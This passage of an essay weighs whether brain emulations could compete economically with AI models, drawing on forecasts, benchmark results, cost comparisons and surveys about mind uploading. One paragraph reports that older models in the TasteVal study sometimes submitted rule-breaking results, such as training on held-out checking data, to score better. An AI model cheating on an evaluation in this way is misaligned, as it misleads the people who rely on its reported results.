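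The faster of those trends wrongly implied that by 2019 a million dollars would buy 10^18 operations per second, enough to emulate a brain with simple model neurons. At the rental price used earlier, $2 an hour for 10^15 operations per second, a million dollars still pays for only about three weeks of that much computing. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom also saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation at that time. Eighteen years later, researchers have tried but not succeeded, mostly because they lack the recordings described above. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for scanning were most likely to hold the field back, and they underestimated how hard it is to work out what the scanned neurons do.

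*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) gives a 50 percent chance of human emulation by 2064 if it ever arrives. In a fifth of the simulated futures, computers never become good enough, so the model's overall chance by 2064 is about 40 percent. That estimate also depends on brains being computable and scans capturing what matters. People sometimes attribute the 50 percent figure to the earlier roadmap. The philosophy paper *Everything and More* cites the right source but omits the condition that emulation ever arrives.

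Sandberg simulated 100,000 possible futures, each with random values for the detail a brain model needs, the money available for computing, the growth of computing power, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would take. Emulation arrived once hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. Of the simulations that produced emulation, a quarter did so by 2053 and three-quarters by 2080. Hardware was the last to be ready in 56 percent of cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

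These shares depend heavily on the model's inputs. When Sandberg used an older set of data on computer prices, the median moved only from 2064 to 2059, but neuroscience became the most common cause of delay, and computers never became good enough in 51 percent of simulated futures. Hanson objected in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that the model makes the price of computing approach a permanent floor by about 2040. Without that floor, some of the hardware delays would be shorter. Sandberg described his inputs as his own guesses, so the 2064 date is best read as one well-informed person's opinion in 2014. His inputs were weakest on neuroscience, which Zanichelli and colleagues now find to be the harder part.

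The model also implies that the cost of the first emulations depends on which requirement is met last. If it is computing, the first emulations will be scarce and expensive. If it is neuroscience, computers may by then be so cheap that a million dollars runs hundreds of emulations at once, or vastly more in extreme cases. Sandberg expected such cheap emulations to cause a dramatic economic shift, because he was comparing them with human workers. But cheap computers would not help an emulation compete with an AI that needs less computing.

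Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed the broadest sample of opinion. They asked when at least one worm, mouse and human would be emulated, defining an emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour is indistinguishable from the original's. The neuroscientists' median dates for a 50 percent chance were 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. For a human, the median dates were 2075 for a 10 percent chance and 2200 for a 90 percent chance.

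The precision of those dates comes partly from the questionnaire, which made respondents pick from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125, then to 2150 and 2200. Someone who expected 2110 had no suitable answer. Only 7 percent of the general neuroscientists and 12 percent of the memory specialists replied. Neuroscientists may also understand how hard the problem is without being able to predict how fast tools will improve. Still, the people who work most closely with brains placed human emulation 60 years later than Sandberg did.

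Schons (2026) is the most optimistic of the recent forecasters. He expects accurate models of a fly or larval fish within three to eight years, a convincing mouse model for about $1 billion in the 2030s, and a human model for tens of billions in the late 2040s. He adds that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay the human model until the end of the century. His human budget is lower than the $100 billion he gives for the first wiring map alone, so he must expect costs to keep falling.

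| Forecast | Method | What it dates | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | trends in computing | enough hardware for a detailed human model | before 2050 |
| Sandberg, 2014 | random draws from personal estimates | first human emulation, if one ever arrives | 2064 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025 | survey | a human emulation that matches the original's behaviour | 2125 |
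| Schons, 2026 | interviews, trends and costs | a convincing but generic human model | late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |

Part of the disagreement comes from the third column. Schons says that the first human models will combine data from many brains and will not reproduce anyone's memories or personality, and he regards transferring a whole identity as a further, more speculative step. A generic human brain might be able to work, but unlike the emulations in Hanson's scenario, it would presumably have to learn language and a trade first. It also would not help a person who wanted to survive through emulation. The survey's question is a closer match for emulations of particular people, and its date is much later.

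All these dates are late compared with the forecasts for AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that prediction markets and models based on computing trends forecast human-level AI in the 2030s. They also cite a large survey of AI researchers, whose median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The same researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116, so their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. But even 2116 is nine years before the neuroscientists' date for a human emulation. None of these comparisons supports Hanson's guess that emulations might reach human level first.

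### How much AI could shorten the delay

A machine that can do research might also do neuroscience faster than people can, which is the best reason to doubt the later dates. Most of the forecasts above extrapolate from past trends or rely on the judgement of people who have only worked at human speed.

AI could greatly reduce the cost of tracing neurons. PATHFINDER uses a neural network trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. The network scores whether joining two fragments would produce something that looks like a real neuron, and the software rejects joins that score badly. In 2023, before this tool existed, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for human checking. If AI did all the checking at no cost, the total would fall by at least 95 percent.

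The brain would still have to be imaged. Wellcome's plan for a mouse brain had 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain has roughly 3,000 times the volume, so the same method would take 300,000 microscope-years, or 60,000 microscopes running for five years. Expansion microscopy should make this considerably easier because it uses light microscopes, which are cheaper and can be faster, and a rich enough project could build thousands of them. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a human wiring map technically difficult but see no fundamental limit to it, since dead tissue can be imaged slowly.

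Other steps are harder to divide among more machines. Technicians must preserve the brain, cut or swell it, and stain it, and chemicals take time to soak through tissue. Animals have to grow before anyone can record from them, and experiments on learning can go only as fast as the animals learn. The steps also depend on one another, because researchers need to know which molecules matter before they stain a human brain for them. If they miss one, they cannot scan that person again, because the first scan destroys the brain. A careful team would therefore test the whole process on mice, and perhaps on monkeys, before accepting a human volunteer. Schons doubts that AI's gains at single steps will multiply across dozens of steps like these, and notes that the field relies on manual skills that take years to acquire. Capable robots would reduce the need for those skills, but they would not speed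 up the chemistry or the animals' growth.

Suppose human emulation needs forty more years of work at the present pace, with thirty for analysis, programming and planning and ten for physical work. If an AI did the first part in one year and the physical work still took ten, emulation would arrive in eleven years. The neuroscientists' date would then be far too late, and a person who is middle-aged today might live to see the first upload.

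But the same AI could also do AI research, where fewer steps involve living tissue. If it also made thirty years of software progress in one year, machines would gain the thousandfold advantage in the earlier examples long before laboratories finished their microscopy. Faster research would then bring emulations sooner without making them any more competitive when they arrived.

Two things could prevent this. AI research needs large computing experiments, which cannot speed up without limit, and machines' software may eventually become about as efficient as it can be. After that, additional delay would not put emulations further behind. The AI could also look for ways to run a brain model with less computation. But somebody would have to compare the more efficient emulation with the original over months or years of experience to know whether the shortcut had changed the person.

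## What AI systems in use show

AI models already choose some research experiments more efficiently than experienced researchers do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The eight tasks resembled the work of AI laboratories, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious requests. Each researcher, human or AI, described an experiment in words. The same coding agent then wrote every researcher's program, ran it on a single chip and reported the result. The researcher used the report to design the next experiment, and could continue until the experiments had used 40 hours of chip time.

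At least two experts tried each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the human standard. The experts needed 2.3 times as much chip time as Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, to reach the same score, though the 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. For GPT-4, released in 2023, the ratio was 0.03. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months, and Opus 5.5 finished 14 percent ahead of the experts.

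People still have a slight lead in forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. Their lead was clearer in the individual rankings, where they took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten a season earlier.

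The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* draws a similar conclusion from a separate test. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It says that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also cites the professionals' large leads on Metaculus, but those had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026, before the summer result.

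### What the work costs

Jaffe and Sherburn recorded the AI's price, which an emulated researcher would have to match. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the coding agent and the chip, while an average run by an expert cost $9,123, including a salary of $119 an hour. The median expert worked for 67 hours, so the average AI run cost about $4.20 for each hour the median expert worked.

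That comparison is too favorable to emulations, because an emulated researcher would also need a chip for the experiments and somebody to write the code. Jaffe and Sherburn ran an older model, Opus 4.8, with no separate coding agent. It did both the research and the coding for $101 in model fees, or about $1.50 per expert hour. It was slightly less efficient than the best experts, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5's costs were comparable on programming tasks that take a person one to two hours, with a median of $1.29 per task, or roughly 86 cents per hour of human work.

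The table applies the break-even condition to these prices, using the same $2-an-hour chip as the earlier worked example. The last column gives the most computing an emulation could use and still match the AI's price, if the emulation worked at the human's pace and had no other costs.

| Work | AI's cost per human hour | Most an emulation could use, in operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier invented example | 11 cents | 5.6×10^13 |
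| GPT-5, programming | 86 cents | 4.3×10^14 |
| Opus 4.8, research and coding | $1.50 | 7.5×10^14 |
| Opus 5.5, research, all costs | $4.20 | 2.1×10^15 |

At real prices, an emulation could therefore cost between 8 and 38 times as much as in the invented example and still compete. One that needs 10^15 operations per second costs $2 an hour, so it could compete only at the highest of these prices. One that needs 10^18 costs $2,000 an hour, which is hundreds of times too much even at that price.

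Some of that room could disappear quickly, because developers may charge much more than it costs them to run the models. Jaffe and Sherburn's work allows a rough estimate of the computation involved. They tested a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking between experiments until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. At 200,000 tokens for each of about 23 experiments, the total would be 4.6 million, or about 70,000 per expert hour. The true total is higher, since the coding agent also generates tokens and the models reread a lot of text. But even 200,000 tokens an hour is only a fifth of what the earlier example assumed. At that rate, and with the same 2×10^11 operations per token, an emulation could compete with an AI sold at cost only if it used less than about 10^13 operations per second.

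The evidence so far suggests that the cost of running the best AI models is not growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that it is, which would make models less competitive with people over time and so help emulations. When models complete software tasks near the limit of their ability, they cost roughly 3 percent of what a person would, and that share has not risen as the tasks have become longer. Opus 5.5's share in TasteVal was also about 3 percent. In preliminary experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn cut the researcher model's fees about fivefold, without any loss in performance, by changing how its software reused earlier text.

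The researcher's own cost matters less when the experiments are expensive. Suppose an AI can reach a result with $1 million of computing for experiments. An emulation that needed 2.3 times as much would spend an extra $1.3 million, so it would be a bad choice even if it cost nothing to run. But an emulation that made better decisions than the AI could be worth its cost. At $2,000 an hour, 67 hours of its time would cost $134,000, and saving 15 percent of the $1 million would more than cover that.

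### Work that is hard to check

People still do better mostly on decisions that a computer cannot mark right or wrong. Developers improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results. This works well for code and mathematics, where software can check the answer, and less well where success takes years to confirm. The November 2026 update from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, included tasks that are harder to check (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

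*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong opinions. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing and an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed.

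TasteVal provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, two models lost about half their efficiency, but with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Models also seldom repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was luck, whereas the strongest experts first measured the random variation and ignored gains smaller than that. Jaffe and Sherburn found no invented technique in the experts' submissions or in 540 of the models' final submissions, so this is not evidence that an emulated expert would have been more original in the same 40 hours of chip time.

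If an emulation of somebody with excellent judgement existed today, it could therefore find work. Finding such a person to emulate would be harder than in Hanson's scenario, where employers can test many copies and keep the best. If it takes ten years to learn whether a research direction was good, an employer cannot pick the best person through short trials. People with long careers have track records, but luck plays a large part in those.

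### Tyler's and Hanson's predictions

Tyler expected machine intelligence to arrive before emulated humans. His standard was a machine that can do the work, and by that standard he was right about much of the economy. General-purpose models already compete with specialists, while nobody has emulated a worm. Human judgement is still better in some areas, but emulations could fill those gaps first only if the gaps lasted for decades.

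He was less accurate in expecting the machines to be modular and easy to repair. The computer scientist Belkin, in *Lena, or the road not taken*, points out that people produced machine intelligence by applying crude optimisation methods to enormous amounts of data and computation, and still have not learned to engineer it from first principles. The result is nearly as hard to interpret as a brain, but it is cheap to run and easy to retrain, which are the properties that matter for the break-even condition.

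Hanson's prediction that human-level AI was probably at least a century away has done worse. METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a person would need. In January 2026 the best model managed software tasks of about five hours. Cotra guessed that month that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, which was already above the long-run trend. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative. The estimate for the new model is very uncertain, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests contained few tasks long enough to challenge it.

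Hanson was right that no single team would suddenly invent general AI. AI has progressed through a long series of improvements by competing companies, but they come too fast for this pattern to keep emulations competitive. Newsroom America reports that METR's original measure doubles every four months, which is eightfold growth in a year.

The uneven results also fit his view that mental work is too varied for one kind of mind to take over all at once. Code is the clearest example. By July 2026, contributors at Anthropic were merging about eight times as much code per day as before AI. A METR study in November estimated that the resulting speed-up in the company's AI progress was perhaps twofold. The figures come from different months and measure different things, but a large gap makes sense because people still have to decide what to build, wait for experiments and check the results. Some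 of the extra output is also worthless. In trials on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, the apparent gains of two older models vanished on retesting. Even for the best models, only about 70 percent of the changes met the maintainer's standards.

This unevenness keeps people employed for now, as Hanson would expect, but it would help emulations only if it lasted until they arrived. His bet on their share of world income is also still undecided.

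### Imitating a particular person

Tyler said in 2008 that there were easier ways to produce simulated humans, and language models have made that true in a limited sense. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questions as that person would. On the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes and behaviour, the model's answers matched the person's about 69 percent of the time. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers only 81 percent of the time, so the model did about 85 percent as well as the people did. A model given only basic facts such as age, sex and race scored about 71 percent on the same measure. The model imitated people less accurately in economic games, where participants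 made choices about real money.

A larger test in 2025, by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, had weaker results. They built "digital twins" from people's answers to hundreds of questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies. The twins' answers were about 75 percent accurate, but a model given only demographic facts did just as well. A model can score highly by giving common answers, even if it can't predict which people will be unusually generous or cautious. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which measures how well the twins predicted such differences, averaged only about 0.2, enough to account for about 4 percent of the variation between people. Detailed personal information did raise the correlation, so the twins captured a little of what distinguishes individuals. They were also less accurate for people with less education, lower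 incomes or strong political views.

A two-hour interview costs perhaps a few hundred dollars, while Schons expects even the later maps of human brains, which emulation would require, to cost tens of billions. A company that wants to know how a thousand customers might react to a product has no reason to wait for brain scans, although it would be unwise to trust the twins on questions where customers differ sharply.

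These imitations copy opinions much better than abilities. A model that imitates a brilliant lawyer after a two-hour interview may pick up the lawyer's politics and manner, but its knowledge of contract law comes from its training, and the transcript would not make it a better lawyer. An employer who needs legal work would therefore use the model without the imitation. When a person's skill consists of decades of cases and half-conscious habits, an interview misses much of it. Only an emulation, or perhaps years of detailed recordings of that person at work, could supply the rest.

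### What an emulation could still sell

Belkin thinks there will probably never be economic demand for what simulated brains can do. His title refers to *Lena*, a 2021 short story by Sam Hughes in which companies run millions of copies of one scanned man to drive vehicles, write reports and translate. Belkin observes that AI already does many of these jobs at least as well as the fictional uploads, and compares using simulated brains to write code with using human brains for long division. This rules out demand for uploads in the story's jobs, but it is weaker evidence about jobs that AI does badly. Hughes chose the jobs for a story, so they don't give much reason to predict that demand will never arise.

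Emulated humans might have an advantage in learning from a little experience. Epoch AI, a research group, had models play the card game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. Newer models scored modestly better than those of a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level. Epoch AI found no sign that they had become better at learning as they played. Human employees often start badly and improve over several months, and TasteVal contains a small example. The experts often described experiments too vaguely for the coding agent, and a monitoring program rejected them, but by the last ten hours of chip time their rejection rate had fallen by 69 percent. A model that needs no training in a job can still beat a person who learns it quickly. Opus 5.5 had about one rejection every two runs, while the experts averaged more than five per run.

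Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing needs of emulations that do not learn, so adding learning would also raise the cost. To profit from the ability to learn, emulations would have to work in jobs where the necessary knowledge is local, changes often and is not written down. There will be fewer such jobs if companies record more of what their staff know, or if developers find a way for models to keep learning.

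Employers might also pay more for emulations because their motives are familiar. An employer can know an emulation's original for years before the scan, and people have long experience of judging one another's honesty. AI models have sometimes cheated. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn threw out submissions that broke the rules to get a better score, most often by training on data reserved for checking the results. Older models chose such a submission as their final one in up to 10 percent of runs. The figure was zero for Opus 5.5, the other leading models and the experts, though Jaffe and Sherburn attribute this partly to careful instructions and tasks that were hard to cheat on. If that result holds in ordinary work, where nobody designs the task to prevent cheating, employers will pay only slightly more for an emulation's honesty.

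The best evidence that buyers would pay for a human mind is that they still pay for human work when AI is available. Good Judgment sells human forecasts to clients who could buy AI forecasts instead, and AI laboratories still employ researchers although they could use their own models at cost. But these buyers are paying for biological people, who can sign a contract, meet a client and take the blame for a mistake. None of them could have chosen an emulation, so nobody knows how much of the price is for the person's judgement, which a copy would share, and how much is for having an accountable person physically present.

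## Surveys and choices: who would want to be emulated

Tyler expected brain emulation to interest only a few hobbyists. Researchers have since asked people whether mind uploading is acceptable and whether they would do it themselves. Answers to these two kinds of question can differ. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans about a brain chip that would help healthy people process information better, 13 percent thought its widespread use would be good for society, but 20 percent wanted one.

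### Approval of uploading

Michael Laakasuo, a psychologist at the University of Helsinki, has led much of the research on approval. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues describe four studies with 952 participants in all. Participants read about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one at a time and copy each neuron's function to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Science fiction fans approved of this more than other people, while people who valued purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters approved less. These patterns held whether the scientist moved into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, and whether or not his body died. People who condemn suicide approved more, so they presumably did not see the loss of the body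 as suicide.

Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, told a similar story to 1,007 paid participants from the research website Prolific. On a scale from 1 to 7, approval averaged 4.58 among people who thought the conscious self ends at death, 4.21 among those who were unsure and 3.91 among those who believed in an afterlife. All three averages are close to the midpoint of 4.

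The American public is more negative. For *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) surveyed 1,099 adults who matched the US census in age, income, education and other respects. One question gave arguments for uploading, such as freedom from disease, and against it, such as the loss of what makes people human. Another asked only whether respondents supported humans uploading their minds in the future. Fifty-nine percent opposed uploading, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a summary of the results.

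The difference may come partly from who uses Prolific. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) asked a Prolific sample and a more representative sample the same questions about AI. The two samples' answers differed significantly on 82 percent of the questions. About 36 percent of the Prolific sample were not religious, compared with 22 percent of the more representative sample. In Laakasuo's 2023 study, 65 percent of participants were atheists or agnostics. Since believers in an afterlife approve less, the near-neutral averages probably overstate approval among the general public.

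The people who approve may not be the ones employers want. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) found more approval among people who scored high on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends. Approving of a fictional scientist is different from volunteering, but if volunteers resemble the people who approve, an employer looking for the humble workaholics Caplan described would have to screen them carefully.

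### Willingness to do it

In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (2024), Thornton, Lang and colleagues asked 128 people whether they would upload if their body were dying, and 38 percent said yes. In a 2020 online survey of 82 people, just over a quarter said yes and almost twice as many said no. Chance could explain the increase, because both samples were small. The later participants had also just spent more than an hour on a website that told the stories of two fictional uploads, with clips from the television series *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. Thornton and colleagues had no control group, so they could not measure how much the stories affected the answers.

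Richer people seem more willing to be uploaded. *Wealthy Americans will go to the extreme to live longer* (Mikhail, 2023) reports on a poll of more than 3,000 Americans by a consultancy and a venture capital firm. In households with incomes above $250,000, 41 percent of people would "download their brain" to live forever, compared with 19 percent in households below $50,000. These rich volunteers could help pay for the technology, but many would own enough to live on without working, and so would add to demand for uploading without making emulations economically relevant.

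Answers to such questions depend heavily on what people imagine they are getting. *The promise of scientific immortality* (Waite and Spencer, 2022) analysed a survey of 5,153 UK adults, of whom 19 percent would like to live forever if scientists could arrange it and 60 percent would not. YouGov's *Will it be possible to live forever?* presented Britons with a more attractive offer, in which they would stop ageing, keep their body at whatever age they liked best and keep their mental abilities. Of those asked, 41 percent said yes and 42 percent said no. Someone who pictures uploading as a comfortable life among friends may therefore answer very differently from someone who pictures a voice trapped in a box.

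### What people have paid for

Nobody can buy an upload, but people can already pay to have their brains preserved. In Waite and Spencer's survey, 13 percent of UK adults, equivalent to about seven million people, wanted to be frozen after death and revived centuries later. Yet only a few thousand people worldwide have signed up with cryonics organisations, which store bodies or heads at very low temperatures, and several hundred are already in storage. In the mid-2020s Alcor, a large American provider, charged about $80,000 to preserve a head and $220,000 for a whole body, while the Cryonics Institute in Michigan charged $28,000 for a body. Many customers pay through life insurance, so price alone is unlikely to explain the more than thousandfold gap between interest and sign-ups.

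Even fewer people have paid for preservation aimed specifically at uploading. Costandi (2026) recalls in *Afterlife* that Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, paid a $10,000 deposit in 2018 to join the waiting list at Nectome, a start-up that planned to preserve brains so that someone could later digitise them. He was the 25th person on the list, and Nectome still does not provide the service.

These numbers may understate the demand for a proven method, because nobody knows whether preservation works. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026) surveyed 334 US physicians. Their median estimate was a 25.5 percent chance that preservation under ideal conditions keeps enough information in the brain for a future revival. Somebody must also develop a method of revival, and the storage company must survive until then. If a customer pays $80,000 for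 what they consider a 5 percent chance of revival, and simply weighs the price against the odds, a certain revival must be worth at least $1.6 million to them. A safe and tested upload might therefore attract people who would never sign up for cryonics.

Some people who pay for cryonics would refuse to be uploaded, because they hope to get a living body back. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) cites a survey of cryonicists in which only about half felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

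Half of a few thousand people is still more than the thousand originals in Hanson's scenario, and even a few volunteers could be enough if their operators can copy them. Having fewer volunteers would mainly make the emulations less productive. In a pool of 2,000 people with a typical range of abilities, the best 20 at a particular job would be at least 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. If each standard deviation adds 20 percent to output, the least productive of those 20 would produce about 1.5 times as much as a typical worker, while the best thousand people on Earth would each produce at least twice as much. That loss matters if emulations are close to breaking even, but it would not by itself make them irrelevant.

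### Why people refuse

Thornton and colleagues gave their 128 participants a list of possible worries about uploading and asked them to rank the three worst. Each participant's worst worry got three points, the second two and the third one. The table groups the worries by subject and shows each group's share of the total points.

| Subject | Worries on the list | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment by others | mental abuse or torture, hacking, ownership of one's mind | 31 percent |
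| Religion and nature | conflict with religion, conflict with natural laws, life should be finite | 21 percent |
| Effects on society | unequal access, preservation of evil minds, impact on humanity | 17 percent |
| Life as an upload | loss of meaning, no body, lack of sensory input | 16 percent |
| Identity | being just a copy or clone | 9 percent |
| Technical failure | loss of the hardware that stores the mind | 6 percent |

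The shares are only a rough guide, because a topic with three worries on the list could collect more points than a topic with one. Identity probably matters more than its 9 percent share suggests. When Thornton and colleagues asked about it directly, most participants had noticeable concerns that an upload would not truly be them, and only 28 percent would accept surviving as a copy. Even so, most thought life as an upload would be worth living, usually as a new chapter rather than a direct continuation of their old life.

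Religion explains only part of the resistance. In Waite and Spencer's survey, 11 percent of people who attended services every week or fortnight wanted scientists to let them live forever, compared with 20 percent of those who never attended, but 60 percent of those who never attended still rejected the idea. Waite and Spencer also found that 22 percent of people aged 16 to 29 wanted to be frozen, well above the average for all adults. *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Laakasuo's 2018 research, in which older people condemned uploading more than younger people did. If people lose interest as they age, the natural customers for uploading, who are close to death, will be among the least enthusiastic, but if today's young people keep their views, demand will grow.

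The list of worries did not include death during the scan. Thornton and colleagues asked about people whose bodies were dying, who would lose little if a scan destroyed their brain. A healthy expert of 40 would give up several decades of ordinary life. Employers would most want to copy people like that, so the 38 percent who would upload when dying is a poor estimate of how many people would volunteer in their prime. Employers could wait until experts die of old age, but many would by then have out-of-date skills or damaged brains.

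Volunteers may also want a more expensive life than employers would like to provide. Just over half of Thornton's participants preferred a physical body after uploading, and life as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular choice. Hanson expects most emulations to work in virtual offices, which are cheaper than robots. One participant compared living forever to a life sentence, and when participants chose between immortality and a fixed period of extra life, 41 percent preferred the fixed period and just over a third preferred immortality.

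The list also omitted cost, although it included the related concern of unequal access. Schons expects a human brain scan to cost tens of billions of dollars even after the first one. At that price, almost nobody could pay for their own, so whoever financed the scans would decide whom to upload. A company would choose people for their skills rather than for how much they wanted to survive.

### Whether refusal would last

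Some people refuse an unfamiliar option mainly because they prefer what they already have, a tendency known as status quo bias. The experiments closest to a choice about emulation concern the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user a lifetime of pleasant simulated experiences. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who proposed it in 1974, expected people to refuse to plug in, and most who hear his version do. Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by telling students that they were already living in a simulation and asking whether they wanted to leave. About half preferred to stay, even when told that in reality they were rich artists living in Monaco. Dan Weijers asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent about half his life in the machine without knowing it, and their answers also split almost evenly.

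Much of the refusal in Nozick's version therefore seems to come from reluctance to leave a familiar life. Uploading might become considerably more popular once people have friends and relatives who live as emulations. But De Brigard's students were in the position of an emulation deciding whether to keep running, which is a different choice from whether to enter the scanner. In most versions of the story, someone who regrets plugging into the machine still has a living brain. A destructive scan is irreversible, so even people without any bias have reason to be cautious.

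Experience would also ease some worries more than others. If the first uploads lived for years without abuse, hacking or hardware failure, people could see that those risks were small. Worries about these risks received 28 percent of the points in Thornton's ranking. Doubts about identity are harder to settle, because an accurate emulation would remember the original's life and say that it had survived, whether or not the original person had. Religious objections do not depend on how well the uploads are doing.

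### Legal status

Tyler thought that an upload would have few rights and that its keepers would confine it for safety. At least some researchers would want it confined. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) calls for safeguards and rigorous selection of the first person to upload, and suggests uploading several AI safety researchers at once in case one emulation behaves dangerously. A volunteer might reasonably see confinement as imprisonment, especially if nobody could say when it would end.

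Public opinion gives some hope of better treatment for emulations. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) draws on surveys of 3,500 Americans, who felt more moral concern for exact digital copies of human brains than for any of ten other kinds of AI. This is some evidence against Caplan's view that people would not care about emulations because they would not see them as human. But only 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences.

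The law has so far moved in Tyler's direction. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against treating AI as a legal person, though no court has had to decide whether a copied human brain counts as AI. Under existing law, someone whose brain has been cut into slices would be dead, and their property would pass to their heirs. Some cryonics customers try to avoid losing their property this way by leaving money in trusts for their revived selves. AI companies' policies on the welfare of digital minds concern trained models. In 2025, for example, Anthropic began letting some Claude models end abusive conversations and promised to preserve the models it had released. Neither measure gives a model wages, property or a right to keep running.

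Rights would attract volunteers, but some rights would make emulations more expensive to employ. At the earlier price of $2 per subjective hour, a copy working a 40-hour week would cost $8.40 per working hour if the law required its employer to keep it running through its time off. Giving a copy the right to fifty more subjective years after a single day's work would cost about $876,000. Few employers would make short-lived copies on those terms, and Hanson's scenario depends on such copies for much of its cheap labour.

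The law could protect emulations more cheaply by letting them retire at a slower speed. At a thousandth of human speed, an emulation would cost about $17.50 per calendar year, which a fund of $350 earning 5 percent could pay indefinitely. The emulation would experience less than nine hours per calendar year, so its friends would have to slow down too if they wanted to keep it company. This might satisfy volunteers who fear deletion, but it would do less for those who fear abuse or want to stay with living relatives.

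Emulations would be cheapest to employ if they had no rights, but informed people would then have the most reason to refuse to be emulated. Employers could still find minds to copy. Somebody might volunteer under good laws that a later government repealed, or a company might obtain the brains of people already in cryonic storage, who cannot withdraw their consent. Denying emulations rights could therefore discourage almost every volunteer and still leave employers with a large workforce of copies.

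### Willingness to be changed

Tyler predicted that uploads would need surgery on their minds as well as a scan, which would put off more volunteers. Many people do not want even a modest improvement to their minds. In the Pew survey, 78 percent of Americans did not want the chip that would help them process information. YouGov's *Computer chip technology* reports that 20 percent would consider having a chip put in their brain, based on a 2024 survey in 17 countries.

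In 2008 Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked healthy young people which traits they would be willing to enhance with a drug. The participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they saw as fundamental to who they were, such as how comfortable they felt with other people, than to enhance traits such as memory. Their moral views predicted whether they wanted an enhancement to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves. This is another reason to be careful about inferring demand for uploading from Laakasuo's studies of moral approval.

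An employer might therefore persuade volunteers to accept a better memory but struggle to persuade them to accept new motives. The wording of the offer would also matter. When Riis, Simmons and Goodwin used an advertising slogan that presented a drug as enabling people to be themselves rather than enhancing them, participants no longer preferred to change less fundamental traits. But they were considering drugs they could stop taking, whereas an emulation could return to an earlier saved copy only if its operator agreed.

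Thornton's participants also ranked what attracted them to uploading. Being there for loved ones after death came first with 165 points, followed by greater happiness with 98 and freedom from physical pain with 81. Enhanced thinking received only 32. Most of these people wanted to keep caring about their families, so an edit that made them care only about work would take away their main reason for uploading.

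## Philosophical accounts, experiments and clinical cases on changing a mind

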